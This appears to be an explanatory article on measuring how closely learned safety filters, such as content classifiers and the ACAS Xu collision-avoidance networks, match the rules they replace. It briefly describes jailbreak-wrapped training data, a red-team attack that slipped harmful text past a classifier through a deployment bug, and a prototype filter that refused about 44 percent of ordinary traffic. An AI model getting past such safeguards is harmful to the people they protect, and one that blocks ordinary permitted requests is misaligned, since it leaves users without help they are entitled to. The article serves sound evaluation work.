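# How Faithful a Learned Safety Filter Must Be to the Policy It Replaces

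## Learned safety filters and the rules they stand in for

A learned safety filter is a trained model that decides quickly, and with little computation, whether to allow something, such as a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a steering command, or a turn in an aircraft's course. It stands in for a reference rule that its builders trust more but cannot practically consult every time. The reference rule may be a written usage policy, a large table of precomputed decisions, or a program that solves an optimisation problem for each input. The filter usually imitates the rule with some errors, so whoever installs it needs to know how often and where it departs from the rule, and whether the departures matter.

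ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a well-documented case. Each second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers laid a grid over seven quantities that describe an encounter between two aircraft (distance, bearing, relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory) and computed a score in advance for every advisory at every grid point. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the grid at 120 million points, which means 600 million scores and more than 2 gigabytes of storage, even after engineers had thinned the original table by a factor of 180. That was too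 large for older certified flight hardware, which could have held a version under 120 megabytes. The three researchers trained a neural network on the table's entries, and the network needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its advisory differed from the table's at about 2 percent of the grid points, but that figure alone is not enough to decide whether the network should be used in flight.

### Three kinds of reference rule

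The ACAS Xu table is a rule that a computer can evaluate exactly. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that certification work on the system treats the table as the formal specification, so any departure from it is an error by definition. But they estimate that the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory to run, and recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes.

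For controllers, the obstacle is computation time. A model predictive controller plans several moves ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first move, and solves the problem again at the next step. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaced such a controller for a simulated chemical reactor with a small network, which cut the average computation time from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) studied a controller that is itself a safety filter. The filter takes a driving command proposed by another program and returns the closest command that keeps the car within its limits or brings it back to them. The exact filter took 176.5 milliseconds on average in a simulation with 50-millisecond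 steps, so it would usually have missed its deadline. Replacing the part that needed the most computation with a network cut the average to between 3 and 5 milliseconds.

A rule of this kind can label any number of inputs, and it may not need a learned imitation at all. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) converted five tables of 944 megabytes each, too large to load on the embedded boards they tried, into branching diagrams of under 3 megabytes each that return the table's advisory at every grid point. The diagrams omit the underlying scores, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft approach at once, so they do not fully replace the tables. Still, it makes sense to look for an exact compression before training an approximate one.

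Other rules can run on a computer but take too much computing power to apply to everything. The main example is a language model that is given the written policy and the content to judge, and reasons to a verdict. OpenAI uses one internally, called Safety Reasoner, and released open models of the same type in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some launches. It also says that the company first runs small classifiers to select content for the slower review.

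Learned filters are used partly because they are cheaper and faster than large language models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, judging other models' answers, cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments with a median wait of 1.89 seconds. A specialised decision model cost $0.044 and took 0.15 seconds, but was 1.7 percentage points less accurate on the pooled public tests. At a million messages a day, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $12,000 a day and the specialised model $44. The cost of using a language model also grows with the number of policies. *Signals and Queries* (2026) considers how to find which of 36 policies bear on a conversation. Asking a language model about each one uses about 69,000 prompt tokens per user turn, while the trained alternative needs one call to an embedding model (which turns text into a list of numbers) and 37 microseconds of ordinary processing. *Are LLM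 Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) also cites delay and volume as the reason it tests mostly small models as judges of AI agents.

Finally, some rules exist only as text, and yield a verdict only when people read them and judge a case. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found that the moderation policies of four platforms run to about 3,000 words at Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta. To get verdicts under Bluesky's policy, two of the researchers judged each of 4,000 posts independently and a third settled their disagreements. Nobody could do that for the whole platform, from which the team collected 1.14 billion posts in ten months. The published text is also only part of the rule. Bluesky does not disclose the instructions its human moderators follow, so the team had to use the detailed rules of the company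 that supplies Bluesky's automated labels.

A learned filter can be several steps removed from the policy it stands in for. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, who were interpreting a written policy. If a small classifier were then trained on Safety Reasoner's verdicts, its agreement with Safety Reasoner would not show how well it follows the experts.

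### How a filter is made

Developers build a filter by collecting inputs, labeling each one according to the rule or the best available reading of it (this label is the reference verdict), fitting a model to the labeled inputs, and choosing a threshold.

With an exactly computable rule, the builder can sometimes calculate how many inputs to collect. Alsmeier and colleagues begin by fixing a tolerance ε, the largest error in the network's output that the controller's design can absorb. Suppose every possible state lies within a distance δ of some labelled state, and the network errs by at most ε₀ at the labelled states. Between a labelled state and its neighbour, the controller's output can change by at most L₁δ and the network's by at most L₂δ, where L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply each function varies. The error anywhere is then at most ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)δ, and it stays within tolerance if

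δ ≤ (ε − ε₀) / (L₁ + L₂).

For the reactor, ε was 0.05, ε₀ was 0.01, and the two steepness limits were about 3.15 and 3.5, which gives a spacing of 0.006. Covering the reactor's four-variable state space at that spacing took 6.4 million runs of the controller. The guarantee depends on L₁ being a true upper limit, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it here from 10,000 sampled states. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is no use for filtering English sentences.

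Builders of text filters have to find or invent their inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built filters against requests for help with chemical and other weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They then had a language model without safety training write queries and answers for each category, and the category determined the label. They created more examples by translating these texts, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Finally, they added a stock of harmless material and fine-tuned language models to tell the two classes apart.

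An expensive model's verdicts can also serve as labels for training a small one. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that sorts records of programming sessions for use as training data. This is not a safety task, but the economics are the same. Labeling with a frontier model cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, while a small model trained on its labels does the work for about $0.06. The two models agree on whether a session is coding work in 83 to 85 percent of held-out sessions. Old labels need checking before they are used for training. When two frontier judges assessed sessions afresh and agreed, their verdict matched PayPal's stored one only 26.9 percent of the time.

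Fitting a network involves choosing what it should imitate. Julian and colleagues found that a network trained to minimise ordinary squared error estimated the table's scores well but often ranked the wrong advisory first, because the best two scores in a cell can be nearly equal. When they penalised underrating the best advisory, or overrating any other, more heavily than the opposite error, the network kept far more of the table's turning advisories. The output of Didier and colleagues' exact filter can jump abruptly between neighbouring states, which a network reproduces badly, so the team trained on a smoother quantity from within the filter's calculation that measures how far the car will unavoidably stray outside its limits.

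Most text filters output a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold for blocking. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the score as the probability that content violates a given policy, and sets the threshold on a separate validation set to meet a chosen target. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding wrongful refusals under fixed limits, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Their earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44 percent of Claude's traffic. The later system, which also had better training data, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

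### Inferring a policy and reading it

A conventional classifier learns only from labelled examples. It "never actually sees the safety policy," as OpenAI puts it, but infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Many boundaries can fit the same examples. These boundaries nearly coincide where examples are plentiful, but in parts of the policy that the training set barely covers, the classifier's verdict depends more on chance details of training than on the policy's wording. If a clause of the policy changes, the classifier keeps applying the old one until someone relabels the examples and retrains it.

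A model that takes the policy as part of its input does not need retraining when the policy changes, and OpenAI recommends this approach where policies change fast or labelled examples are scarce. But such a model may still apply the policy incorrectly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger open model scored 46.3 percent and Safety Reasoner 52.2 percent on a test that counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels under several policies at once. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. Majumdar and colleagues similarly found that one leading model did almost equally well on random Bluesky posts whether its prompt contained the policy or a selection of past decisions. Llama Guard, a specialised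 safety model, did much worse than the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

A model that reads the policy needs its fidelity to that policy measured as much as a classifier does. Choosing between the two also involves less of a trade-off than it used to, since models such as the 9-billion-parameter *CoPE* (2025) accept any written policy and return a verdict in under 200 milliseconds.

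### Counting disagreements

Write R(x) for the reference verdict on an input x and F(x) for the filter's verdict, with 1 for block and 0 for allow. If inputs arrive according to some distribution D, the disagreement rate is

d = P(F(x) ≠ R(x)), with x drawn from D.

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which the filter and the rule differ. For ACAS Xu, a disagreement is any difference in advisory, and for a controller with a continuous output, it is a difference larger than a stated tolerance. When the verdict is either allow or block, a disagreement is either a missed violation, which the rule would block but the filter allows, or a false block, which the rule would allow but the filter blocks. The counts below are invented, except for the share of violations, 2.7 percent, which Majumdar and colleagues found in a random sample of Bluesky posts.

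| | Rule blocks | Rule allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 216 | 84 (false blocks) | 300 |
| Filter allows | 54 (missed violations) | 9,646 | 9,700 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

The disagreement rate is (54 + 84) / 10,000, or 1.38 percent. Recall, the share of what the rule blocks that the filter also blocks, is 216 / 270, or 80 percent. Precision, the share of what the filter blocks that the rule also blocks, is 216 / 300, or 72 percent. A filter that allowed everything would disagree with the rule on only 2.7 percent of the same traffic, and its recall would be zero.

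Precision and recall can differ widely in practice. Bluesky's own moderation system, part automated and part human, had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on the random posts. Every post it flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the violations. The recall figure is rough because the sample contained fewer than thirty violations. All these quantities depend on the distribution of inputs. Among posts chosen for their resemblance to ones Bluesky had already flagged, 34.6 percent were violations, and a filter's disagreement rate could be quite different there.

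### Fidelity, correctness and safety

Fidelity means agreement with the reference rule. It does not establish that the rule is right or that the system containing the filter is safe, although people often take it as evidence of one or the other.

A rule can fall short of what people expect of it, as the ACAS Xu tables do. Earlier researchers wrote down ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system should have and proved them for some of the networks that imitate the tables. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables for the same ten properties and found that four fail on at least one table. A perfectly faithful filter would reproduce those failures, so a less faithful network that satisfies a property its table violates may well be better.

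Simulations by Julian and colleagues suggest that departures from a rule can help or hurt, and a disagreement rate does not distinguish the two. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, their first network led to about 18 percent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it imitated. They attribute this to the network interpolating smoothly between grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest one. But that network took fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so they split it into 45 small networks trained on an updated table. The first version of these had 25 percent more near-collisions than the table. Two corrections to the training brought the rate down to roughly the table's.

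Safety also depends on the system around the filter. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that no one had yet proved that the 45 networks keep the aircraft from colliding, whatever their starting positions. Such a proof has to follow both aircraft through a whole sequence of advisories. The surrounding system can be designed to tolerate an error of known size, as the reactor controller was. It can also fail to act properly on a correct verdict. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, one reported attack seemed to defeat them completely. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to a bug in the deployment code, which let the system deliver up to 128 more tokens of harmful text after the output classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier's verdicts against the constitution would have scored this case as correct.

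## Establishing what the policy says about each case

An engineer testing a filter against the ACAS Xu table can look up the table's advisory for every test input. With a written policy, people or models have to label the inputs, and some of their labels will be wrong. The measured disagreement between the filter and the labels then mixes the filter's errors with the labellers' errors. If a filter needs to match its policy on 99 inputs in 100, labels that are right on 90 in 100 are too inaccurate to test whether it does.

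### Verdicts from people

Usually two or more people apply the policy independently, then discuss the cases on which they differ or pass them to another reader. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), for example, two annotators judged in 60 trials whether a clinical chatbot had covered the information it was meant to provide, and they agreed on 55. The five disagreements were mostly about how strictly to read the criteria for escalating a case, and the annotators resolved them by discussion. When a discussion like this settles how to read the policy, that reading belongs in the written guidance so that later annotators don't have to settle it again.

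How often people agree depends heavily on the cases. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, to model responses from nine test sets. They were unanimous on 87.7 percent of responses on average, ranging from 100 percent on ordinary instructions to 64 percent on one set of jailbreak attempts. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gave each item and the relevant rule to ten paid annotators. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels 81.6 percent of the time overall and 72.6 percent on responses written to fall near the policy's boundary. Cases near the boundary are also the hardest for a filter, so the labels are least reliable on the cases most important to test.

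More annotators help if their mistakes are independent. If three annotators each err independently on 10 percent of cases, a majority vote errs on only 2.8 percent. Voting helps much less when annotators share a misreading or have a lasting difference of outlook. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 chatbot responses to mental-health messages. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves, was between 0.087 and 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists differed most over suicide and self-harm, and the differences were consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described clinical outlooks that put safety, engagement with the patient or cultural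 context first.

Raters can differ more on a five-point quality score than on a choice between allow and block, so these figures can't be converted into a disagreement rate. Still, averaging the three scores would produce a standard that none of the psychiatrists applies. The policy's owner has to decide which outlook to follow and write it down before labelling starts.

### Cases the policy does not settle

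Some disagreements arise without anyone making a mistake, because the policy does not settle the case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. "Legitimate viewpoints" is ambiguous because different political traditions understand it differently. Vagueness can remain even when a policy defines harmful content clearly, since it may not specify how harmful a post must be to be removed. A judge that has to answer "allow" or "block" picks one reading, and the label does not show that other readings were possible.

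A third label, "unsettled", keeps these cases visible. One way to find them is to label each case twice, under a strict and a lenient reading, and mark those where the verdict changes. ASSEBench, a collection of transcripts of AI agents at work, has paired human labels of this kind, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* puts the share of ambiguous cases at about 10 percent. *BabelSafe* records a five-to-five split among its annotators as a tie. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) also looks at cases instead of wording, treating a policy's ambiguity as the disagreement among stakeholders about which concrete actions comply.

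Unsettled cases widen the range of possible disagreement rates. If they make up a share u of the inputs, and the filter disagrees with the policy on a share e of the rest, the overall rate will be between (1 − u)e and (1 − u)e + u once someone decides the unsettled cases. If u is 10 percent and e is 2 percent, the range is 1.8 to 11.8 percent. Evaluations should report both u and e, since annotators can lower e by calling every hard case unsettled.

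Rewriting the policy can shrink u. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from American law: instructions modelled on the canons that judges use to read statutes, and a procedure that repeatedly revises a rule so that readers apply it more consistently. Both showed initial promise in its experiments. *CoPE* kept only policies on which raters agreed at least 90 percent of the time. It argues that under a vague policy, a model can score well by following general cultural ideas of what looks offensive, without applying the text. However, results on high-agreement policies reveal little about the looser ones that many platforms have.

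### Models as judges

Human panels are too expensive for large test sets, so builders often have a language model label most cases and use people to check its labels. This method can work well on small samples. The model judge in *When Patients Cut In* matched the annotators' resolved labels on 58 of the 60 trials. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people labelled 60 responses for compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Model judges agreed with each person at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

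Judges do worse on difficult material. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models of the time check 5,000 responses against the same Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on only 67.5 percent of the responses. On BeaverTails, a public set of labelled questions and answers, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of model annotators disagreed on the labels for 10 to 20 percent of samples. Models can also cite different rules for the same content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* describes a post that one model labelled intolerant because it targeted Christians and another labelled merely rude because of its crude language.

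*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested whether judges' verdicts depend on a policy's wording as well as its meaning. The study reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent, for example by moving the exceptions to the front. It counted how many verdicts changed beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. This excess reached 9.1 percent. Across the four small models in the main test, between 18 and 43 percent of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases, where the strict and lenient human labels agreed. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess from rewording, although 31 percent of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases. The test takes little enough compute to run on any judge before relying on its labels.

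Models trained specifically to read policies also fall well short of matching gold labels, the carefully checked verdicts used as the standard in a test. The table gives fuller results from OpenAI for its gpt-oss-safeguard models. The first column shows results on the test mentioned earlier, in which a model must be right on every policy at once. The other two show F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on two public test sets.

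| Model | Every policy right | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safeguard training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column looks worse than the performance on any single policy would. If the prompt held ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3 percent would correspond to about 92.6 percent on each. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the figure per policy is unknown. But the first column is the relevant one for a filter that enforces many policies at once.

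### From the judge to the policy

When a judge supplies the test labels, the test measures how much the filter disagrees with the judge. The filter may disagree with the policy more or less than that, within limits that follow from a short argument.

Write F(x) for the filter's verdict on an input, J(x) for the judge's and R(x) for the correct verdict under the policy, and let d(F, J) be the share of inputs on which filter and judge differ. If the filter matches the judge on some input and the judge matches the policy, then the filter matches the policy too. So wherever filter and policy differ, at least one of the other two pairs must differ as well, which gives

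d(F, R) ≤ d(F, J) + d(J, R).

The same reasoning applies to any ordering of the three. Applied to d(F, J) and to d(J, R), it gives a lower limit, and together

|d(F, J) − d(J, R)| ≤ d(F, R) ≤ d(F, J) + d(J, R).

This is the triangle inequality, with disagreement rates as the distances. When the only verdicts are allow and block, an exact formula also holds. If the judge differs from both the filter and the policy on an input, those two must agree with each other. Writing q for the share of such inputs,

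d(F, R) = d(F, J) + d(J, R) − 2q.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports agreement rates for all three pairings of a filter, a judge and human labels. Sandoval and Topcu added a correction layer to Beaver, an existing safety classifier, and tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of prompts and responses with human labels. The judge was GPT-5-Nano, a small language model. The corrected filter agreed with the judge on 92.0 percent of items, and the judge agreed with the human labels on 91.95 percent. If the human labels stand for the policy, these two disagreement rates are 8.0 and 8.05 percent, so the filter could disagree with the policy on anywhere from 0.05 to 16.05 percent of items. The rate is lowest if the filter departs from the judge almost exactly where the judge is wrong, and highest if it departs only where the judge is right. If the filter's departures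 from the judge were independent of the judge's errors, the rate would be about 14.8 percent.

Sandoval and Topcu also compared the filter with the human labels directly and found 91.6 percent agreement, so the actual disagreement was 8.4 percent. The formula then gives a q of about 3.8 percent, so the filter matched the human labels in nearly half the cases where it disagreed with the judge. This result is approximate because the figures come from slightly different samples of the dataset. The human labels are also a stand-in for what the policy says. Annotators made them for the dataset, not under the policy given to the judge, so part of the 8.05 percent may reflect a difference between the two rules.

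Correcting a filter to match its judge can lower its agreement with human labels, and a builder who checks only against the judge would not see the drop. Another classifier, WildGuard, had been trained on part of the WildGuardMix dataset and agreed with the human labels on 98.7 percent of items from it. The correction raised WildGuard's agreement with the judge, GPT-5-Nano, from 93.2 to 94.5 percent but lowered its agreement with the human labels to 95.7 percent.

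A builder can also use the formula to decide how to spend a limited budget for human labels. Measuring d(F, J) requires no human labels. A random sample labelled by people gives d(J, R), and human review of cases where the filter and judge differ gives q. All three must be measured on the same distribution of inputs, and each has sampling error. Without the human review, a builder has only the upper limit, which is never lower than the judge's error rate, so comparing a filter with a judge that is wrong on 8 percent of inputs cannot by itself show that the filter is wrong on fewer.

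Disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them is making errors, even when nobody knows the right answers. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 differed on 32.5 percent of the Model Spec responses. If the Spec settles every case, one of them was wrong each time they differed, so at least one judge was wrong on 16.2 percent or more of all the responses.

### Keeping the teacher out of the test set

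In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained a small filter on the verdicts of a large model, the teacher, but did not use the teacher to label the test set. They explain that scores would then have measured agreement with the teacher, and the teacher itself would have scored perfectly by construction.

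Their teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 training prompts in seven categories of harm. They tested the teacher and its students on 6,361 other prompts, using labels from the public benchmarks that supplied those prompts. On their main reference benchmark, the teacher's F1 averaged only 0.556 across the seven categories. Across the whole test set, it blocked 73.6 percent of harmful prompts and 4.8 percent of harmless ones. If the teacher had labelled the test prompts, the quarter of harmful prompts that it missed would have counted as harmless.

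Teacher labels would also have counted some of the students' correct blocks as errors. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters against the teacher's 8 billion, blocked 77.1 percent of the harmful prompts, though it also blocked 10.3 percent of the harmless ones. With teacher labels, every harmful prompt that DistilBERT blocked and the teacher missed would have counted as a false block.

Independent labels can be wrong too. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues mapped each benchmark's categories to their own seven and did not check the results against human judgment. Every model, including the teacher, had recall near 14 percent on "harmful advice". The researchers attribute this to a poorly defined category, but a faulty mapping would produce the same pattern. Only human review of a sample could distinguish the two explanations.

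### When the policy changes

A gold label records what one version of a policy required. When OpenAI reused its 2022 moderation set to test gpt-oss-safeguard, it had to adapt one of its current policies to allow for changes since the set was labeled. After a policy is revised, a filter that perfectly reproduces the old version is wrong on every input whose verdict changed.

The triangle inequality applies here too, with the old policy in the judge's place. If a filter disagrees with the old text on 1 percent of traffic, and the revision changes the verdict on 3 percent, the filter disagrees with the new text on between 2 and 4 percent. To estimate the 3 percent, a builder can run a judge on stored traffic under both versions and have people review the cases where its verdict changes. The review matters because some verdicts will change in response to new wording alone. The *CoPE* team used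 this kind of comparison to find labelling errors in its training data. Rare consequences of a revision may not show up in stored traffic, but a language model can write examples. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* includes a prompt for generating short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate another.

Two image benchmarks from 2026 test whether filters follow a change of policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took unsafe images and edited each one to remove only the offending element, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the same images under five policies. The most permissive allows all of them, and the strictest, which forbids even a kiss, blocks 59 percent. A model fine-tuned on labels from the permissive policy learned to classify every image as safe and scored zero under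 the other four.

Piao and colleagues conclude that current filters cannot carry over from one policy to another, but their example is extreme because its training data contained no violations. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the model's F1 under that policy from 70 to 84 and reduced performance much less under the others. Accuracy under the most permissive policy fell from 47 to 41 percent, and F1 rose slightly under two of the three policies in between. Their remedy, reinforcement learning with the policy in the prompt, raised the starting model's average from 48.7 to 49.4 at best.

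In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 2,000 questions about 265 images under 28 policies. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a clear face, a licence plate or an identity card, and a majority vote settled each fact. Short programs then applied the policies to these facts, so nobody had to be asked for a verdict. For example, a rule for social media blocks identity cards but allows faces, while a rule for street-view maps blocks both. When a policy changes, only the program has to change, so this is an attractive way to maintain a gold set wherever a policy can be reduced to observable facts. Human auditors found 95 percent of the resulting labels reasonable. People who answered the same questions without seeing the labels matched them 88 to 90 percent of the time.

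To measure whether a filter follows the active policy, Song and colleagues pair questions that concern the same image and type of risk but have different correct answers. A pair counts as correct only if the filter gets both questions right. The Policy Shift Score is the share of correct pairs for each combination of image and risk type, averaged over all combinations. A filter that ignores the policy and always gives an image the same verdict scores zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, had an F1 of 59.2 but a Policy Shift Score of only 3.2. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 70.6 and a Policy Shift Score of 50.6.

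Song and colleagues trained their own filter, PolicyShiftGuard, in two rounds. In the first, they shuffled the order and names of the policies in the prompt so that the model could not rely on their position. In the second, they showed it the same image under a policy that blocks it and another that allows it, and penalised the model unless its score for blocking was clearly higher under the blocking policy. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 76.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 72.1, up from 20.6 and 4.8 for the model it was built from. Without the second-round penalty, its F1 was 59.2.

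PolicyShiftGuard still failed badly on one unfamiliar rule. The privacy policy held back for testing is meant for a bank's identity checks and reverses the usual rule by blocking every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard answered 15.3 percent of the privacy questions in that part of the test correctly, far below chance, as one would expect if it were still applying the ordinary rule. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92 percent correctly. A filter that accepts any policy as text therefore needs a new test, with new labels, whenever the text changes in substance.

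## Choosing a measure of disagreement

A builder who has reference verdicts can compare a filter with them in several ways, and different measures can rank the same filters in opposite orders. The oldest and simplest measure is the percentage of examples on which the two agree. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik used it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which described a program that turned a neural network into a decision tree people could read. They called the tree's rate of agreement with the network its fidelity, and the percentage of test examples it classified correctly its accuracy. On records of votes in the US Congress, accuracy was 90.8 percent and fidelity 95.9 percent. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, accuracy was 87.6 percent and fidelity only 85.7 percent.

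### Raw agreement

Fidelity in Craven and Shavlik's sense is raw agreement, or one minus the disagreement rate. It works for any number of possible verdicts, but it is not very informative when one verdict is much more common than the others.

Boniol and colleagues, for example, compared five of the 45 small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with the tables they imitate, one network for each of the five tables. They separated the states in which the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", meaning no action, from those in which it is a turn. The last column below adds overall agreement, calculated on the assumption that 95 percent of states need no action.

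| Network | Agreement, no action needed | Agreement, manoeuvre needed | Overall at 95% no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% | 96.3% |

For the first network, the overall figure is 0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44, or 95.7 percent. A filter that always returns "clear of conflict" scores 95 percent, so on this measure the network is only 0.7 percentage points better than no collision avoidance at all. If fewer than about 3.8 percent of states needed a manoeuvre, that filter would score higher than the network.

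The overall scores also rank the networks misleadingly. The second and third networks reproduce the most turns, yet they have the two lowest overall scores, and the third scores below the filter that never acts. A builder who used overall scores to compare several training runs on one table could easily pick the wrong run. Nobody would choose among these five networks, since each imitates a different table.

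We can compare the other measures on an example of 10,000 states, 500 of which need a manoeuvre. At its rates, the first network matches the table on 9,287 of the 9,500 no-action states and 287 of the 500 manoeuvre states. Some of the mismatches on the 500 may be turns of the wrong strength or direction, but for simplicity we assume that all are missing turns. The network then misses 213 manoeuvres and, by coincidence, also orders 213 needless ones. For a content filter, these errors would be missed violations and false blocks. We compare the network with the filter that never acts and with an invented cautious filter that misses only 50 manoeuvres but orders 596 needless ones.

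### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected from two unrelated sources that each kept their own overall rate of ordering turns, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The table and the network each command a turn in 5 percent of the states, so by chance they would agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of them. Their observed agreement is 95.7 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.957 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.55. For the filter that never acts, observed and chance agreement are both 95 percent, so kappa is zero.

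Kappa therefore exposes a filter that does nothing, but it still combines the two kinds of error. The cautious filter and the network both have a kappa of 0.55, although the cautious filter misses fewer than a quarter as many manoeuvres. Kappa also changes with the traffic, so it can't be used to compare filters tested on different traffic. With the same two agreement rates, the network would have a kappa of 0.29 if only 1 percent of states needed a manoeuvre and 0.63 if 20 percent did.

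### Separate rates for the two errors

The direct remedy is to report two error rates. The network misses 42.6 percent of the manoeuvres in the table and issues a needless one in 2.2 percent of the states where the table has none. Neither rate depends on how common manoeuvre states are, so the rates alone don't show how many errors of each kind occur. Here, manoeuvre states are so much rarer than the others that both rates amount to 213 states. More than two in five of the network's manoeuvres are therefore needless, which becomes clear if the counts or the precision are also reported.

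Measuring both rates requires suitable test inputs. The safety benchmarks that Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose contained only harmful prompts, so no filter could make a false block on them. To measure false blocks, the researchers set aside 600 harmless prompts, many of which look like violations. Their smallest generative student wrongly blocked 3.8 percent of the harmless prompts, one percentage point less than the teacher.

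A driving study shows more fully what the two rates add. The official evaluator for NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving software, checks whether a planned path would cause a collision or leave the drivable area, using exact scene data that a car on the road does not have. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) replaced these checks with a simpler geometric rule that can run on a map predicted from camera images. The rule simulates the drive and tests the car's four corners and centre against a grid of 0.4-metre cells. It is hand-written, but the researchers still had to measure its fidelity, as they would for a learned filter.

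They first tested the rule using true maps, on 5,300 paths, and it agreed with the official evaluator on 91.0 percent of decisions. Always answering "safe" would have scored 73.5 percent. Recall was much less even:

| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the drivable area | 0.995 | 0.631 |
| Collision | 0.931 | 0.792 |

The rule missed 37 percent of departures from the drivable area and 21 percent of collisions, but its alarms were nearly always right. That suits one of its uses, picking out unsafe paths as negative examples for training the driving model. It would be a poor choice as a planner's only safety check because it misses too many unsafe paths.

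Yu and colleagues took the paths from 1,060 of 12,146 scenes, selected because their planner had failed a safety check there. Violations were too rare in the other scenes to measure recall well. Always answering "safe" would score far above 73.5 percent on the full set, so the 91.0 percent applies only to the difficult scenes.

### The worst slice

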